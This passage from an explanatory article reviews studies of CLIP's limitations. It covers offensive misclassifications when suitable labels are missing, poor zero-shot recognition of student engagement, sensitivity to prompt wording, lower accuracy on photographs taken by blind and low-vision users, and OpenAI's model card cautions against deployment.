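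Generated pictures might have peculiarities that photographs lack, so Augustin and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, for pictures close to the text embeddings of four short phrases, including descriptions of a spoon on a wooden table and a bar in space. The real images they found produced the same errors, which confirms that the problem isn't limited to generated pictures. The search doesn't measure how common these errors are, because the researchers looked for pictures that fitted the suspected pattern.

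The stone bridge is the only picture for which CLIP plainly chose the wrong class from the list. ImageNet has a class for viaducts, which Augustin and colleagues consider the correct answer. It has no class for waffles or for spoons in general, so a classifier that must choose from its list can't label those pictures correctly. "Waffle iron" is arguably the best answer available for a waffle, but CLIP's high confidence in such a poor match is misleading.

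### A missing answer

When the right label is missing from the list, CLIP may choose a harmful one. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) used OpenAI's ViT-L/14 to classify 10,000 photographs of faces. The list had 14 classes that combined race with gender. To test for offensive errors, the researchers added three crime-related classes, such as "thief", and four non-human ones, such as "animal".

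CLIP put 35.0% of the children aged three to nine into a crime-related or non-human class. When the researchers added a "child" class, the share fell to 4.3%. For ages 10 to 19 it fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, and for people in their thirties it hardly changed (13.9% to 13.4%). The photographs and the model were the same in both tests, so most of the errors for young children depended on the lack of a suitable class.

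The missing class doesn't explain all of these errors, because the original list did contain classes for Black men and Black women. CLIP still assigned 14.4% of the photographs of Black people to insulting, non-human classes, compared with at most 7.6% for any other group.

Adding classes can also lower accuracy. In another test by the team, the same model recognised 59.2% of celebrity photographs when choosing from 100 names, but 43.3% when choosing from 1,000.

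### Bored students and attentive ones

CLIP may give nearly equal scores to two states that look different but have similar descriptions. Goyal, Shah and Rao (2026), in *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition*, tested this on 300 ten-second webcam videos of students, which people had rated on a four-point scale from "not engaged" to "highly engaged". CLIP's ViT-B/32 compared one frame from the middle of each video with a description of each level.

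The best of three sets of descriptions gave 37.0% accuracy, while always choosing the most common engagement level would give 35.3%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, never exceeded 0.07 for CLIP. All the similarities between frames and descriptions lay within a range of about 0.07. The correct description did not typically score highest for any engagement level. In a two-dimensional map of the image embeddings, frames clustered by student, and each cluster contained a mix of all four levels.

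CLIP's scores for the four levels hardly depend on engagement, and one description tends to score highest for every student, much as CLIP often gives both pictures of a left/right pair the same caption. This is stronger evidence that CLIP treats the levels almost as synonyms than the range of the scores, which Goyal and colleagues base that conclusion on. They consider the range of 0.07 narrow, but it isn't narrow for CLIP. At a logit scale of 100, a lead of 0.07 makes one class about 1,100 times as probable as another, and the "cat" in the earlier example needed a lead of only 0.04 to reach 98%.

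The embedding could still contain information about engagement that the map doesn't show. The map reduces 512 dimensions to two and mainly shows the largest differences, which here are between faces and rooms. A linear classifier could find a weaker signal, as one did for the colours of cubes and spheres. Goyal and colleagues suggest that test but leave it for later work.

It's also uncertain how well people would do with the same frames. People rated whole clips, while CLIP received only one frame from each, which may not show a yawn or a glance away. Even models trained for this task reach only about 60% accuracy on the dataset. So CLIP may have made some of its errors because the frame lacked the evidence, not because it failed to use what was visible.

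### The same classrooms in other words

Goyal and colleagues then gave CLIP 1,168 photographs of whole classrooms. Here the four levels came from visible behaviour. Raising a hand counted as the highest level, reading or writing as the next, leaning over the table as a low one, and using a phone or bowing the head as the lowest. The correct answer for a photograph was the average over its students. These are CLIP's results with three sets of descriptions:

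| Description of the highest level (shortened) | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Most students are highly engaged | 14.4% | 0.10 |
| Students are focused, raising hands, showing curiosity | 24.7% | 0.26 |
| Excited, curious students with highly alert posture | 67.3% | 0.60 |

Rewording the descriptions was enough to raise accuracy by 53 points. The result with the third wording shows that the image embedding held much of the information needed to recognize what was happening in a classroom, and that the first descriptions didn't make use of it. The first result alone could have led someone to conclude that CLIP couldn't recognize classroom activities.

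The third set, which describes moods and posture, unexpectedly did far better than the second, which names the behaviours that determined the correct answers. This makes it hard to choose a good wording without testing it on labelled photographs. The 67.3% also slightly overstates CLIP's accuracy, because Goyal and colleagues chose the best wording using the same photographs they tested it on. For comparison, always choosing the highest level would be right 54.5% of the time.

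On the webcam frames, by contrast, the three wordings gave 31.3%, 35.0% and 37.0%. Another wording might do better, but this pattern fits a problem in the image or its embedding better than one in the descriptions.

### Photographs by blind and low-vision users

CLIP is an obvious choice for apps that describe the surroundings to blind people, but the users of these apps take different photographs from the ones CLIP was trained on. Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) tested 25 CLIP models on two collections of such photographs and two from the web in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*. They gave every collection the same number of classes per task, because a collection with more classes to choose from would have been harder.

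On average, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower on the photographs taken by blind and low-vision users. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for a large ViT-g/14 to 22.8 points for a ViT-B/32 trained on less data.

One cause is the kind of object in the picture. For one of the collections, 67 people filmed things that mattered to them, including white canes, Braille devices and sensors that signal when a cup is full. The team compared how CLIP named these with how it named everyday objects such as keys, giving it 20 options each time.

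| Object | Filmed alone | Filmed among other things |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday object | 58.9% | 50.9% |
| Object that assists blind people | 41.8% | 25.8% |
| Object that only blind people use | 36.5% | 22.6% |

A likely explanation is the training data. Massiceti and colleagues searched the captions of three large public datasets for names of both kinds of object. Names of everyday objects appeared 16 to 17 times as often, after adjusting for how many names of each kind they searched for. Models trained on more data recognised both kinds of object better, but the gap between the two stayed about the same, so a larger crawl of the web would probably not remove it.

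Image quality is another cause. Someone who can't check the screen may cut off part of an object, cover it with a finger or take the picture in the dark. Poor lighting and partly hidden objects lowered CLIP's accuracy most clearly. Some of these pictures would be hard for sighted people too, so this part of the gap isn't purely a disagreement between CLIP and people.

CLIP's accuracy also depends on how an object is described. Blind users often describe things by touch, for example as "plastic" instead of "yellow". CLIP was about 7 points less accurate when the description gave an object's material than when it gave its colour. Captions in the public datasets mention materials about a quarter as often as colours.

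To reduce the gap for assistive objects, the team replaced each name with five example photographs and compared new pictures with those. This gave higher accuracy and a smaller gap than either the plain names or longer descriptions written by a language model. So comparing CLIP's image embeddings can identify some of these objects better than matching pictures to names. The method helped only in some situations, and someone has to take five photographs of each object.

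The same weaknesses appeared in examples from three systems built on CLIP, including the image generator DALL-E 2. Someone who relies on such a system to identify a medicine or a cane can't check the answer by looking.

### What OpenAI says about using CLIP

OpenAI's *Model Card* for the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP puts "any deployed use case", commercial or not, out of scope. It also advises against undeployed uses, such as image search in a constrained environment, without thorough testing on the kind of images involved with a "specific, fixed class taxonomy", because CLIP's performance varies so much with the list of classes. It excludes surveillance and facial recognition however well the model performs, and limits use to English. People nevertheless downloaded this version from Hugging Face about 6.4 million times in one month, though a download doesn't necessarily lead to a deployed product.

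The evidence supports the advice to settle the list of class names before testing. Someone who tests CLIP without "child" in the list would learn little about how it classifies children once that name is added, and an accuracy of 67% with one set of classroom descriptions doesn't predict the accuracy with another. Anyone who changes or adds a class name after the test needs to test again.

A test needs pictures that match the intended use as well as a fixed list of labels. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels chose the right one of two labels for 99.2% of the SCAM photographs when the writing on the notes was covered, but for 33.9% when it was visible. A developer who tested only the covered versions would have had no warning of this drop.
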